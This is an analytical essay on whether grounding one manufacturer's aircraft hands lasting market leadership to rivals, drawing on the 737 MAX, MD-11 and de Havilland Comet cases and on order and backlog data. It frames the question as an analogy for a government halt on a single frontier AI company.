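# When one manufacturer's aircraft is grounded and its rivals keep flying: who gains, for how long, and what follows for halting one AI leader

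## Groundings, orders and what counts as market leadership

A grounding is an order or decision that stops an aircraft type from flying until engineers understand a fault and fix it. A type is an aircraft design that a regulator has certified as one product. Groundings usually follow fatal accidents. British authorities withdrew the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in service, in 1954, and regulators around the world stopped the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. Neither decision restricted rival manufacturers, so Boeing and Douglas continued with their own jets while the Comet was grounded, and Airbus kept selling the A320neo during the MAX grounding.

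A grounding like these is a type-specific halt, which binds one product or one company while competing products stay in use. The company whose product must stop is the halted firm, and a competitor not bound by the halt is a rival. Does the halt pass the market lead to the rival, and if so, does the rival keep it? The same question arises for artificial intelligence, because a government might one day order only the frontier AI leader, the company with the most capable AI model at the time, to stop. Aviation has the longer record, and aircraft makers publish their order books.

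### What a grounding stops, and who can impose one

Before an airliner can carry passengers, a regulator has to approve its design by issuing a type certificate. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose *How it Works* describes a process that ends with two documents, a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for building copies of it. Under the federal regulation *Type certificate*, the type certificate covers the design, its operating limitations and the rules the FAA has checked it against. A major change to the design needs new approval. According to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*, this can be an amendment to the existing certificate. Boeing certified the MAX as an amendment to the certificate of the older 737.

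The regulator in the maker's home country has the most direct power to ground a type, since it approved the design. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA's emergency order of 13 March, barred US airlines from operating those two models and everyone else from operating them in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. Wreckage and satellite data pointed to similarities between the crashes, and the agency treated the possibility of a shared cause as enough reason to issue the order, without claiming to know the cause.

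Other states can also ground an aircraft, and in 2019 they did so before the United States. In its *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, barred foreign airlines from flying the MAX commercially into, within or out of the EU from the evening of 12 March. Airlines and regulators from dozens of countries grounded their fleets while the FAA was still vouching for the aircraft, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The legal basis for some of these actions was uncertain. A state may act against aircraft on its own register, but Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires members to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if these meet minimum standards. FlightGlobal's *Why the Max grounding challenged principle of mutual recognition* observed that blanket bans on the MAX in national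 airspace appeared to contradict this principle.

In less publicized cases, regulators tend to follow the home authority. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains that for products built abroad, the agency usually acts on a safety finding by the foreign regulator that oversees them. The FAA can still stop a foreign design from flying in the United States, as it did in October 2026 with the Elixir, a French-built trainer, after a fatal accident (Ryan 2026, *FAA Grounds Elixir Aircraft Following Fatal Accident*).

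An airline can also park its aircraft voluntarily, as UPS and FedEx did in November 2025 after an engine came off a UPS MD-11 freighter during takeoff at Louisville. Boeing, which had taken over the design when it merged with McDonnell Douglas, recommended the halt, according to Hubenko (2025), in *UPS, FedEx ground planes after Louisville crash*. But a voluntary halt doesn't bind other operators. FreightWaves' *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection* noted that Western Global, a small Florida carrier, had six MD-11s in operation. The FAA's directive, issued a day after UPS and FedEx made their decision, covered those too.

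A grounding stops at one design because the legal test is about a design. Regulators usually act through an airworthiness directive, a binding rule on how operators must inspect, limit or repair a product. Under the US regulation, the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and considers the condition likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. SKYbrary's *Airworthiness Directive* reproduces the definition used internationally, which is essentially the same. A competitor's aircraft has a different type design, and the state of competition is not part of the test.

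Which aircraft a grounding covers depends on their engineering. Six days after grounding the MD-11, the FAA added the DC-10 and the MD-10 because their engine pylons (the structures that hold the engines) had a similar design. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) put the total at 167 aircraft on the US register. Boeing's newer models kept flying, as the older versions of the 737 had in 2019. So a grounding can leave most of the halted firm's own products in service.

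A grounding also leaves much of the manufacturer's work unrestricted. The 2019 order applied to aircraft operators. It did not forbid Boeing to build, sell or redesign the MAX, and it allowed for production test flights and for experimental certificates to support design changes. An order against one AI company could stop the training of new models, the company's internal use of its existing models, or their release to customers. A grounding most resembles a stop on release, while a stop on training would restrict design work, which the 2019 order did not do.

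A grounding lasts until the regulator lifts it. In 2020 the FAA withdrew its emergency order through the *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, but a directive replaced it and required corrective action on each aircraft before further flight. Airlines also had to train pilots and carry out maintenance, so the fleet returned to service after the order ended.

### How airlines buy aircraft

Airlines order aircraft years before they expect to fly them. An order reserves a production slot, a place in the factory's schedule with a delivery date. The airline pays a deposit when it signs and further instalments as the date approaches, but it pays most of the price on delivery, as Reuters' *Boeing plane deliveries hit record; Airbus wins on orders* (2015) explained.

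Boeing (2026) reported that it held $59.4 billion in advances and progress billings at the end of 2025, a figure that includes its defence contracts as well as airliners. Its commercial aircraft division delivered 600 aircraft that year, up from 348 the year before, and the division's revenue rose from $22.9 billion to $41.5 billion.

Airbus ended 2025 with 8,754 aircraft on order, having delivered 793 during the year (Airbus, 2026). At that pace, filling those orders would take eleven years. Boeing had more than 6,100 aircraft on order, or about ten years of work.

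A manufacturer whose aircraft is grounded loses cash almost at once, because airlines are reluctant to accept and pay for aircraft they cannot fly. Its rival cannot gain that cash as quickly, because an airline that switches to the rival joins the back of the queue unless another customer gives up a slot or a leasing company has one to spare. Leasing companies, which buy in bulk and rent to airlines, can shorten the wait for some, but their slots are part of the same factory's output. Two of them, Aviation Capital Group and Avolon, ordered 75 A320neos each in October 2026, according to Orient Aviation's *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October* (2026).

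### Net orders, deliveries and backlog

Net orders are new orders minus cancellations in a period. Deliveries are finished aircraft handed to customers in that period, and backlog is the number of aircraft ordered but not yet delivered. According to Orient Aviation, Airbus booked 1,376 new orders in the first ten months of 2026 and lost 71 to cancellation, leaving 1,305 net orders. It delivered 621 aircraft in the same months, so its backlog grew by 684, before any other adjustments.

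A company can lead on one of these measures and trail on another. Take two invented manufacturers, Alder and Birch, over a single year:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog on 1 January | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| New orders | 900 | 550 |
| Cancellations | 100 | 50 |
| Net orders | 800 | 500 |
| Deliveries | 400 | 600 |
| Backlog on 31 December | 4,400 | 5,900 |

Alder won the year's sales contest comfortably. Birch delivered half as many aircraft again and still has the longer queue.

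Now suppose that a regulator grounds Alder's main type the following January, and Alder delivers only 50 aircraft that year. Birch's factory is already full, so Birch delivers 600 again. Its share of deliveries jumps from 60% to 92%, but its delivery revenue hardly moves, so the rival's own output matters as much as its share.

In practice, one manufacturer can lead on orders while the other leads on deliveries. In 2025 Boeing took 1,173 net orders to Airbus's 889, while Airbus led on deliveries and backlog. Air Data News' *Boeing edges Airbus in net aircraft orders in 2025* attributed the contrast to the difference between winning orders and turning a backlog into finished aircraft. In 2014 Boeing led on deliveries, with a record 723 airliners, while Airbus led on orders, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. Orders are the better guide to what airlines want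 now, because deliveries depend on what airlines wanted several years earlier and on how well the factory is running.

Boeing's net figure of 1,173 orders for 2025 reflects conversions and accounting adjustments as well as cancellations, as Kamel (2026) noted in *Boeing beat Airbus for jet orders and hit seven-year delivery high*. Forecast International's *Airbus and Boeing Report December 2025 Commercial Aircraft Orders and Deliveries* leaves out the accounting adjustments and gives 1,167 gross orders. Gross orders could not be lower than net orders if cancellations were the only difference. Boeing puts its backlog at "over 6,100", while Gulf News' *Boeing annual orders top Airbus for first time in 7 years* gives 6,720 unfilled orders. The difference probably reflects the same adjustments, which remove orders that Boeing is not confident of filling. Neither discrepancy changes who led in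 2025, though one might in a close year.

### After the halt, because of the halt, and for how long

Suppose that Birch is ahead of Alder three years after the grounding. It would take different evidence to show that the grounding put Birch ahead, and different evidence again to show that Birch will stay ahead.

Once we have chosen a measure, we can tell whether a rival led after the halt by counting. Gulf News made a claim of this kind when it wrote that Airbus had dominated deliveries "in the aftermath" of the two MAX crashes. That phrase means only that Airbus's dominance came after the crashes, though many readers will take it to mean that the crashes caused it.

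Showing that the rival led *because* of the halt requires a comparison with what would probably have happened without it. The rival may already have been ahead or closing the gap, or something else may have held the halted firm back. The Daily Upside's *Boeing regains its swagger in heated rivalry with Airbus* credited Airbus's deeper backlog to years of better sales, and some of those years may have come before the crashes. Fortune (2025) attributed Boeing's low deliveries in 2024, when the MAX had been back in service for more than three years, to strikes and safety reviews. The term "transfer of leadership" applies only when a rival overtakes the halted firm because of the halt, not merely after it.

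A transfer of the lead to a rival counts as durable here if it still stands five years after the halted aircraft returns or, for AI, after the halted company's next new model. If the original version never comes back and the maker returns with a redesigned one, the five years start with the redesign. For the 737 MAX, which the FAA cleared in November 2020, the five years ended in November 2025.

The five-year test is this reference's own, not a standard from aviation or economics. Some cutoff is needed because almost any rival looks strong while its competitor cannot deliver. But with order queues of about ten years, many of the aircraft a maker delivers at the five-year mark were ordered before the halt, so deliveries alone could make an old advantage look like a lasting effect of the grounding. Net orders react sooner and serve as a check. Five years is a very demanding test in AI, where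 companies replace their models far more often than Boeing replaces its aircraft.

### Three answers to test

One answer is that the grounding decides which manufacturer leads the market. Airlines need seats, so they turn to the rival. Once they have pilots, spare parts and maintenance crews for the rival's aircraft, they have little reason to switch back. If this is right, a rival that was level or behind should pull ahead around the time of the grounding and stay ahead after the grounded type returns. People often tell the story of the Comet this way.

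Another view is that the rival was already winning because it had a better or better-timed aircraft, and the grounding only made that trend more visible. The evidence would lie mostly in the years before the grounding, in orders that airlines had already placed and in rival designs that were already further along. If this view is right, a halted firm could lose the lead permanently for reasons that have little to do with the halt.

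The remaining answer is that the rival gains, but only as much as it can build. The halt sends customers to the rival, but the rival's deliveries rise slowly or not at all, and the halted firm keeps many of its customers because no one else can deliver sooner. On this account, the rival may already have been ahead, but the halt probably doesn't settle the contest, at least while both makers have full order books. Fortune described Airbus and its suppliers as struggling to raise output after the Covid-19 cuts, and Euronews (2026) still reported production constraints at Airbus a year later. At the start of December 2026, Airbus needed a record 160 deliveries in one month to reach its target of 870 for the year, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026). A manufacturer in that position may be able to charge more or choose among its customers,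 but it cannot fill the halted firm's place in airline fleets faster than its factories allow.

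## The view that the Comet's grounding lost Britain the jet market

The British de Havilland Comet is the usual example of a grounding that lost a manufacturer its market to rivals. The Comet entered service in May 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, and the British government withdrew the type's certificate. The Comet did not return to airline service until October 1958, the month Boeing's 707 entered service, and American jets went on to outsell it.

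In November 1954 John Profumo, a junior aviation minister, told Parliament that the loss was a "great national disaster" (Hansard, 1954). Frank Beswick, speaking for the opposition, said that brilliant men had tried to build an aircraft "years ahead of its competitors" and that their first attempt had not succeeded. After the second crash of 1954, the American magazine Time wrote that the worst of the pressure on US planemakers was over.

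Later writers treat the loss as permanent. Key.Aero's *de Havilland DH106 Comet* says the Comet's problems gave the 707 and the Douglas DC-8 most of the early jet orders. New Atlas puts the delay at more than four years and says the public lost confidence in the aircraft. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* says the withdrawal of the certificate opened the market to other manufacturers.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

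1. In early 1954 de Havilland had a lead in jet airliners.
2. The halt removed that lead.
3. Airlines that would have bought Comets turned to other makers.
4. Those airlines did not come back.

Records from the 1950s support the first premise, and also the second if "the halt" includes the fault that caused it. The fourth premise is true of most customers, but not of the largest. The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the least evidence.

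### A lead with 44 orders behind it

De Havilland had built only military aircraft during the war. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company decided that another conventional airliner would be a mistake and started designing a jet, the Comet, in September 1946. The state-owned British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) and the Ministry of Supply, the department that bought aircraft for the government, signed a contract for it in January 1947, so the factory could prepare for production long before the first prototype flew on 27 July 1949. BOAC began passenger service with the Comet on 2 May 1952.

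The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice the height of existing airliners, and BOAC's Comet timetable cut the journey from London to Tokyo from 86 hours to 36. The Engineer's *This week in 1950* reprints an estimate, made before any airline had used the Comet, that it would cost about 20% less to run per ton-mile of payload than the best airliners then flying. No other company had a jet airliner on sale. When the Comet fleet stopped flying in April 1954, Boeing's jet transport had not yet flown.

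The first version, the Comet 1, had only 36 seats and a short range. De Havilland's export hopes rested on the later Comet 2, which had more powerful engines, and Comet 3, which could carry up to 76 passengers and was meant for Atlantic routes. Time counted 33 Comet 2s and 11 Comet 3s on order in April 1954, together worth $71 million. A ministerial statement in Hansard (1955) gives BOAC's share of these orders.

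| Customer | Comet 2 | Comet 3 |
|---|---|---|
| BOAC | 12 | 5 |
| British Commonwealth Pacific Airlines | 3 | 0 |
| Japan Air Lines | 2 | 0 |
| Pan American World Airways | 0 | 3 |
| Others (by subtraction) | 16 | 3 |
| Total | 33 | 11 |

The other Comet 2 customers included Air India, Panair do Brasil and a Venezuelan airline. For the Comet 3, newsreel notes from 1954 held by Learning on Screen list Air India as the only customer besides BOAC and Pan Am, which would account for the remaining three. Some accounts add the American carriers Capital and National, but this seems inconsistent with Time's description of Pan Am as the only US airline ever to have ordered foreign aircraft.

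So de Havilland led by 44 jet orders to none. But BOAC, which the British government owned, had placed 17 of the 44, and one or two large purchases from a rival could have erased the lead. The same newsreel notes list options on another 100 Comets. An option lets an airline buy later without committing to, so the airlines holding them would have been the easiest customers to lose.

### Three crashes and two halts

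De Havilland lost a customer to an accident before anyone grounded the Comet. In March 1953 a Comet crashed at Karachi on its delivery flight to Canadian Pacific Airlines, killing all eleven people on board, and the airline cancelled its remaining Comet order.

On 2 May 1953 a BOAC Comet broke up in a storm soon after leaving Calcutta. The aviation minister told the Commons that all 43 people on board had died (Hansard, 1953). An Indian court of inquiry concluded that severe gusts, or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in the storm, had overstressed the structure, and other Comets kept flying.

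On 10 January 1954 another BOAC Comet crashed into the sea off the Italian island of Elba in good weather, killing 35 people. BOAC voluntarily suspended its Comet passenger services the next day, but the aircraft's certificate stayed in force. A committee drawn from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which handled certification for the minister, considered every cause its members could think of. These included metal fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads, but the committee was thinking mainly of the wing. It judged fire the most likely cause, and engineers made many modifications. The Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body, told the minister that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation but that "everything humanly possible" had been done. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March.

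Sixteen days later, on 8 April, a Comet on charter to South African Airways broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. BOAC stopped flying its Comets again that night (Hansard, 1954). By 12 April the minister had withdrawn the certificates of all British Comets, and Profumo promised the Commons a "major national research project" into the crashes (Hansard, 1954).

This sequence makes it difficult to blame the grounding for what followed. BOAC had already halted flights briefly, and another Comet crashed after they resumed. If the minister had not withdrawn the certificates in April, more Comets would probably have broken up, and airlines would have abandoned the type anyway. Stewart argued in *Comet Questions* (1954), published in the Spectator a week after the Naples crash, that no aircraft can succeed if it keeps having unexplained accidents. Some passengers had waited for the Comet to return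 after Elba rather than take a slower aircraft, but Stewart doubted that they would do so again after Naples.

The second premise is therefore easier to defend if it says that the fault in the Comet lost de Havilland its lead by causing the grounding.

### What broke, and the story about square windows

On 18 April Sir Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation research centre at Farnborough, decided to test a whole Comet cabin for fatigue. An airliner's cabin is pressurised in flight, so the metal stretches slightly on every trip and relaxes on landing. Hall's staff set out to repeat that cycle thousands of times on the ground.

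Investigators put a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights into a purpose-built tank and filled both the tank and the cabin with water. They used water because it hardly compresses. If the cabin had burst while full of air, the explosion would have been as powerful as a 500-pound bomb and would have destroyed the evidence. Pumping more water into the cabin raised the pressure to the level of a normal flight, 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, while machinery loaded the wings to imitate gusts. About every 1,000 simulated flights, the staff raised the pressure by a further third as a check.

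The tests began in early June, and the cabin split on 24 June after 1,830 simulated flights, which brought its total to 3,060. De Havilland had expected it to last about 10,000. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. This spread is consistent with a single cause, because nominally identical structures under high stress can differ in fatigue life by a factor of nine or more, and these three differed by less than four.

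De Havilland's own test had misled it about the cabin's resistance to fatigue. In 1953 the company put a section of cabin through 18,000 pressure cycles before it cracked, which seemed to show that the design was safe. But engineers had previously loaded the same section to twice its working pressure, permanently stretching the metal at the most heavily stressed points and reducing the stress there in later cycles. The section therefore resisted fatigue better than any Comet in service. The court nevertheless declined to blame de Havilland, which had followed what was then good engineering practice.

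When investigators reassembled the Elba wreckage, they traced the first fracture to the Comet's roof, where two small openings held aerials for the radio direction finder. The court thought the crack had probably started at a bolt hole near a corner of the rear opening. Popular accounts, including one in the Kaiserslautern American, a local newspaper, usually blame square windows instead, and the FAA also blames "squarish" windows. There is some truth in this, since the cabin in the tank failed at the corner of an escape-hatch window.

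The court attributed the failure to excessive stress around the corners of windows and other openings, which details such as bolt holes raised further. Measurements on the tank aircraft put the stress at the edge of one window at about 70% of the metal's breaking strength. De Havilland had calculated a much lower figure, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin, which hid the peak. New Atlas goes too far in calling the square windows a myth and writing that the window corners were not the source of the failure, since that fits the Elba aircraft but not the one in the tank.

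New windows alone would not have been enough, so De Havilland planned to lower the stress throughout the cabin. The fault in 21 small aircraft also meant strengthening the Comet 2 and Comet 3, the versions that foreign airlines wanted to buy.

### What the halt cost

De Havilland stopped all work on the new Comets within weeks of the Naples crash. According to Time, three Comet 2s were already in flight tests, with deliveries to British airlines four months away, and another fourteen were more than half finished. By July, about 180 people, 7.5% of the workforce, had left the Airspeed factory in Portsmouth. Duncan Sandys, the minister of supply, told the Commons that he could find replacement work quickly only by ordering more aircraft than the armed forces needed, and he would not do that (Hansard (1954)).

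BOAC also lost $280,000 a week in fares when it closed its South American routes. Beswick told the Commons that the airline had more than £4 million worth of Comet 1s it could not use and had paid another £4.5 million in instalments on Comet 2s. About a fifth of its planned capacity had depended on Comets.

The government then absorbed much of de Havilland's loss. It bought 29 Comets for rather more than £9 million, excluding engines, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1958). Thirteen were Comet 2s for the Royal Air Force, and most of the others went to testing and research. Beswick called the number of test aircraft "ludicrous" and suggested that the real purpose was to rescue the company. The minister denied that the government had bought more than it needed, but he openly referred to "the rescue operation".

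By 1956 some MPs thought the rescue had been too generous. In an exchange in Hansard (1956), one of them pointed out that de Havilland had just reported record profits for 1955. Reginald Maudling, by then the minister of supply, replied that the de Havilland group did much more than build airliners and that the prices were fair. The halt did not bankrupt the company, so if Britain lost the jet market in these years, it was because of lost time and customers.

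### Four to six months, or four and a half years

In April 1954, hardly anyone expected the Comet to be out of airline service until 1958. An MP told the Commons that there must be "no question whatsoever of abandoning the Comet", and the minister agreed. The Evening Standard, a London newspaper, said there could be no doubt about the Comet 1's successor, whatever people thought of the Comet 1 itself. Flight International's *Out of this nettle* reported that France's civil aviation minister had called the British effort "not broken, but only slowed down". Stewart was gloomier about British aviation as a whole, though he thought fatigue was an unlikely cause of the crashes because the aircraft had flown so little.

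De Havilland's own estimate of the delay was more careful than most. One of its executives told Time that even if investigators found the cause the next day, the company "would have lost between four and six months". The tank test led investigators to the cause about eleven weeks after the Naples crash. Adding those weeks to the estimate gives a loss of less than nine months, but the actual gap in airline service was almost 54 months.

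The investigation explains only a small part of the difference. The court reported in February 1955, ten months after the grounding. Redesigning, building and certifying a new version took the other 44 months. Hansard (1955) records that by April 1955 BOAC had ordered nineteen Comet 4s for delivery between 1958 and 1960, so BOAC was already planning to wait at least three years.

An earlier return to airline service may have been possible. The government required the RAF's strengthened Comet 2s to earn a full passenger certificate before they entered service, so de Havilland could presumably have offered a similar aircraft to airlines. Some design work also continued during the grounding, since the Comet 3 prototype first flew in July 1954. BOAC made a commercial decision to wait for an aircraft larger than the Comet 2, and it might soon have wanted one even if no Comet had crashed.

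Defenders of the traditional view can reasonably reply that, without the fault, British airlines would have had Comet 2s from the late summer of 1954, with the Comet 3 to follow. De Havilland would have spent those years selling jets and learning from their daily use, with no competitor in service, instead of proving that its cabin was safe. Even if the grounding caused only part of the delay, the whole head start was gone by the time the Comet 4 entered service on 4 October 1958.

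### Where the customers went

No other company had a jet for sale in 1954, so airlines turned to propeller aircraft when the Comet was grounded. BOAC tried to borrow Lockheed Constellations from Qantas, the Australian airline, and discussed buying new ones. By November it was considering the Douglas DC-7D, a proposed airliner with turbine-driven propellers. The first companies to gain from the grounding were therefore American makers of propeller aircraft. An airline that bought a Constellation as a stopgap could still choose a Comet later.

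Some British politicians feared that the damage would spread beyond de Havilland. Robert Perkins, a Conservative MP, read the Commons a telegram from a sales agent for the Bristol Britannia, a British turboprop. The agent warned that if BOAC, Britain's national airline, ordered the DC-7D or even kept negotiating for it, a major foreign airline would stop considering the Britannia. Perkins got the telegram from the Britannia's manufacturer, so it is hardly neutral evidence, but the worry was reasonable because foreign buyers watched what BOAC chose.

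The records of individual Comet customers are patchy. Japan asked de Havilland to postpone its two Comet 2s. British Commonwealth Pacific Airlines was rumoured to be cancelling its three, but by November the airline no longer existed. Governments had agreed to wind it up and pass its routes to Qantas, as Profumo had told Parliament the year before, so the order might have been lost even without a crash. Pan Am never received its Comet 3s because de Havilland did not put that version into production. BOAC later ordered slightly more Comets than the seventeen it had been waiting for.

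None of this establishes that airlines chose American jets *because* the Comet had been grounded. The postponements and rumours of 1954 came before any airline could order a rival jet. When American jets went on sale, airlines compared them with the Comet 4. A buyer might have rejected the Comet over its reputation or delivery date, both of which trace back to the crashes, or simply over its size, which does not.

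The outcome was lasting. De Havilland built 114 Comets of all versions, including prototypes. If the five-year test starts with the redesigned aircraft's return, it ends in October 1963, and Britain had not regained the lead by then.

In a House of Lords debate in February 1956, one peer traced the American lead to the Second World War rather than to the Comet crashes (Hansard, 1956). Britain's Air Staff had decided that troop transports were not war machines and kept factories from building them. The United States built them in large numbers and moved quickly into airliners when the war ended, years ahead of British industry. Beswick had also listed British disappointments besides the Comet, including the uneconomic Hermes and the giant Brabazon, which was scrapped. On this account, the American industry was already stronger in 1952, and the Comet was an exception that might not have lasted.

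## The view that the Boeing 707 would have won anyway

When the British government withdrew the Comet's certificate in April 1954, the prototype of the Boeing 707 was about a month from leaving its factory near Seattle. Boeing had started work on it in April 1952, just before the Comet carried its first paying passengers and a year before a Comet broke up near Calcutta, so the crashes cannot explain why the 707 existed. The argument against blaming the grounding is that Boeing, with a great deal of military help, was already building a bigger airliner that was cheaper to run, and would have overtaken the Comet even if the Comet had never had a fault.

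### A tanker that could become an airliner

In 1952 Boeing seemed unlikely to lead the airliner market. About 99% of its production up to then had gone to the US armed forces, according to *Boeing Co. v. Renegotiation Board*, a United States Tax Court ruling on the company's military profits. Boeing had sold only about 55 of its latest airliner, the propeller-driven Stratocruiser, and had lost money on it.

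But Boeing knew how to build large jets. Its B-47, which the Air Force ordered in 1948, was the first jet bomber with swept-back wings and could exceed 600 mph. The B-47's engines hung in pods below the wing, as the 707's later did. Boeing was also building the B-52, which weighed more than twice as much as the B-47.

These bombers created a need for the aircraft that became the 707. Bombers extended their range by refueling in flight, but Boeing's existing tanker, the KC-97, had propellers. A B-47 had to slow down and descend to meet it, which left both aircraft exposed to attack. Boeing asked the Air Force several times for a contract to build a jet tanker, but Congress had not given the Air Force money for one. In 1952 Boeing's managers went ahead without a customer. They were confident that the Air Force would eventually buy tankers and that airlines would eventually want jets. They told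 their engineers to put the military use first where the two conflicted.

The prototype cost about $16 million, but Boeing spent only $1.7 million of that in 1952, mostly on engineering. The company could still have cancelled the project when Comets began breaking up. It continued, and the prototype first flew on 15 July 1954, three weeks after the Comet cabin split in the Farnborough water tank.

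Charles Bright's *The Jet Makers* (1978), a history of the American aerospace industry, explains why the gamble was cheaper than it looked. During the Korean War the United States taxed "excess" profits, measured against a company's earnings in 1946–1949. Those had been lean years for Boeing, so its effective tax rate was 82%. Each dollar of development spending it could deduct therefore cost it only 18 cents in after-tax profit, compared with 32 cents for Douglas and 52 for Lockheed. The Tax Court later ruled that Boeing could not charge its 1952 spending on the prototype to its Air Force business, but by then the 707 was in service.

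Lockheed won the Air Force's 1954 design competition for a jet tanker, but Boeing got a production order because it already had a prototype, while Lockheed's design was still a drawing. While building the tanker, the KC-135, Boeing found and fixed most of the early production problems at government expense. In 1955 the Air Force also let Boeing build the 707 on the same line, so the airliner could use tools made for the tanker. Harold Watkinson, the British aviation minister, told the Commons in November 1956 that the tanker work had put Boeing's jet two or three years further ahead than anyone had expected a year earlier (Hansard). Boeing still did not break even on its jetliner until 1964.

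Boeing might still have profited by learning from the Comet's mistakes, which Crosscut's *How Boeing changed the world* (2010) argues was an advantage of not being first. But Boeing's test pilot Tex Johnston recalled that its engineers had chosen a much thicker cabin skin months before anyone knew of the Comet's weakness. The Comet's success may have influenced Boeing more than its failure did. William Allen, Boeing's president, watched the Comet fly at the Farnborough air show in 1950, and Bright thinks its performance may have helped convince the company that jets would work.

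### Why Pan Am bought both American jets

On 13 October 1955 Pan American World Airways ordered 20 Boeing 707s and 25 Douglas DC-8s. Douglas was the leading maker of propeller airliners, and the DC-8, its first jet airliner, was still only a design. Juan Trippe, who ran Pan Am, had believed in jets longer than most American airline executives and had earlier ordered three Comet 3s.

Trippe ordered from both companies to keep competitors waiting. Bright explains that Pan Am was first in line at both factories, so it secured all the early production of American jets. Its competitors could not get jets sooner by going to the other maker. They still had to buy them, because an airline with much better aircraft could take passengers from every airline that lacked them.

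Other orders followed within months. American Airlines, Air France and Continental chose the 707, while United, KLM and Eastern chose the DC-8. Two former Comet customers also chose American jets. Japan Air Lines chose the DC-8 and, in 1956, Air India chose the 707. By the start of 1958 Boeing had sold 150 jets and Douglas 133, and neither model had yet carried a passenger.

These customers did have a British alternative. When airlines were choosing jets in late 1955, the Comet 4s that BOAC had ordered were due from 1958, about when Boeing and Douglas were promising theirs.

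The strongest evidence comes from BOAC, which had more reason than any other airline to stay with the Comet. In October 1956 the government let it buy fifteen 707s for about £44 million, including spares (Hansard, 1956). Watkinson explained a week later that by the spring of 1956 airlines had ordered 200 of the American jets, 80 of them for BOAC's competitors on the North Atlantic. He said British industry could have matched them only with a "nut-and-bolt copy", which would have arrived a year or two after Boeing's aircraft. He added that BOAC needed fifteen at most, too few for any British manufacturer to set up a production line.

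The government held to this view after the Comet 4 entered service. In December 1958, eleven weeks after the Comet 4 opened jet service across the Atlantic, Frank Beswick asked whether its success might justify reviewing the Boeing order. The government replied that BOAC's competitors would soon have 707s or DC-8s on the route and that BOAC needed comparable equipment (Hansard, 1958). The Comet 4 was smaller and designed mainly for routes to the east and south.

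### Twice the seats, and more

The table compares early versions of each aircraft. The Comet figures come from Smithsonian magazine's *Comet's Tale* and AirlineRatings, and the 707's seats, range and speed come from New Atlas. Bright judged that the DC-8 did not outperform the 707.

| | Comet 1 | Comet 4 | Boeing 707 | Douglas DC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 36 | 81 | up to 181 | six abreast, like the 707 |
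| Range (miles) | 1,500 | 3,225 | 3,000 | similar to the 707 |
| Cruising speed (mph) | 460 | 503 | 600 | similar to the 707 |
| Engines | 4 de Havilland Ghost | 4 Rolls-Royce Avon | 4 Pratt & Whitney JT3C | 4 Pratt & Whitney JT3C |
| Entry into service | 2 May 1952 | 4 October 1958 | 26 October 1958 | 18 September 1959 |
| Number built | 114 Comets of all versions | 77 of the 114 | 1,010, including 154 of the smaller 720 | 556 |

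The Comet 4 and the first 707 had similar ranges. The Comet's published range was slightly longer, but published ranges depend on the load and fuel reserve, so the difference means little. Boeing gained a clear lead in range only with the 707-320, which entered service in 1959 and could carry 141 passengers about 4,300 miles.

Size and speed mattered from the start because the number of seats multiplied by speed gives the passenger-miles an aircraft can fly in an hour. Rosenberg and Thompson found in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* that this figure rose enough with each new airliner to keep lowering the cost per passenger-mile.

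BOAC flew both jets, so its accounts allow a direct comparison. *Economics of the VC10*, an article based largely on the airline's annual reports, gives the cost of one flying hour in 1961–62 as £461.80 for the 707 and £294.73 for the Comet 4. The 707 cost 57% more per hour, but it could seat up to 141 passengers, or £3.28 per seat. The Comet could hold 81, or £3.64 per seat, only 11% more than the 707. The article gives the Comet 48 seats, BOAC's original, spacious layout, which would raise its cost to £6.14 per seat and unfairly favour the 707.

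The 707 also flew farther in that hour. At the cruising speeds in the table, a seat cost about 0.55p per mile on the 707 and 0.72p on the Comet, in decimal money, making the 707 about a quarter cheaper. The real difference was probably somewhat smaller, since no aircraft cruises for a whole flight.

That saving depended on filling the 707's seats. On these figures, a 707 needed about 106 passengers to match the cost per passenger of a full Comet. An airline with quieter routes had reason to prefer the Comet, and several bought it. But the Comet was at a serious disadvantage on the North Atlantic, where the big orders were.

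### Twenty-two days

On 8 April 1954, the day of the Naples crash, the 707 was about 54.5 months from its first passenger service. The Comet was out of airline service for almost 54 months and returned just 22 days before the 707 entered service.

The halt therefore used up de Havilland's head start without putting the Comet behind. Something other than lateness was holding the Comet back. If the date of arrival had decided sales, the Comet 4 and the 707 would have sold in similar numbers. The DC-8 is stronger evidence, because it entered service almost a year after the Comet 4 and Douglas still built seven times as many.

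The Comet's reputation, rather than its size, might explain why it lost sales to the 707, and sales totals cannot separate the two. But BOAC trusted the Comet enough to order nineteen more after the crashes and still wanted 707s for the Atlantic, and the government gave capacity as the reason. De Havilland may have lost some customers because of the Comet's reputation, but BOAC's case suggests that it would have lost the most valuable route because of size alone.

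### What an unbroken Comet might have become

All of this is based on the Comet 4 as it was in 1958, after the grounding had helped to shape it. If de Havilland had been selling Comet 2s and 3s since 1954, the profits might have paid for a successor the size of the 707, and the engineers who spent those years on a safer cabin could have designed that aircraft instead.

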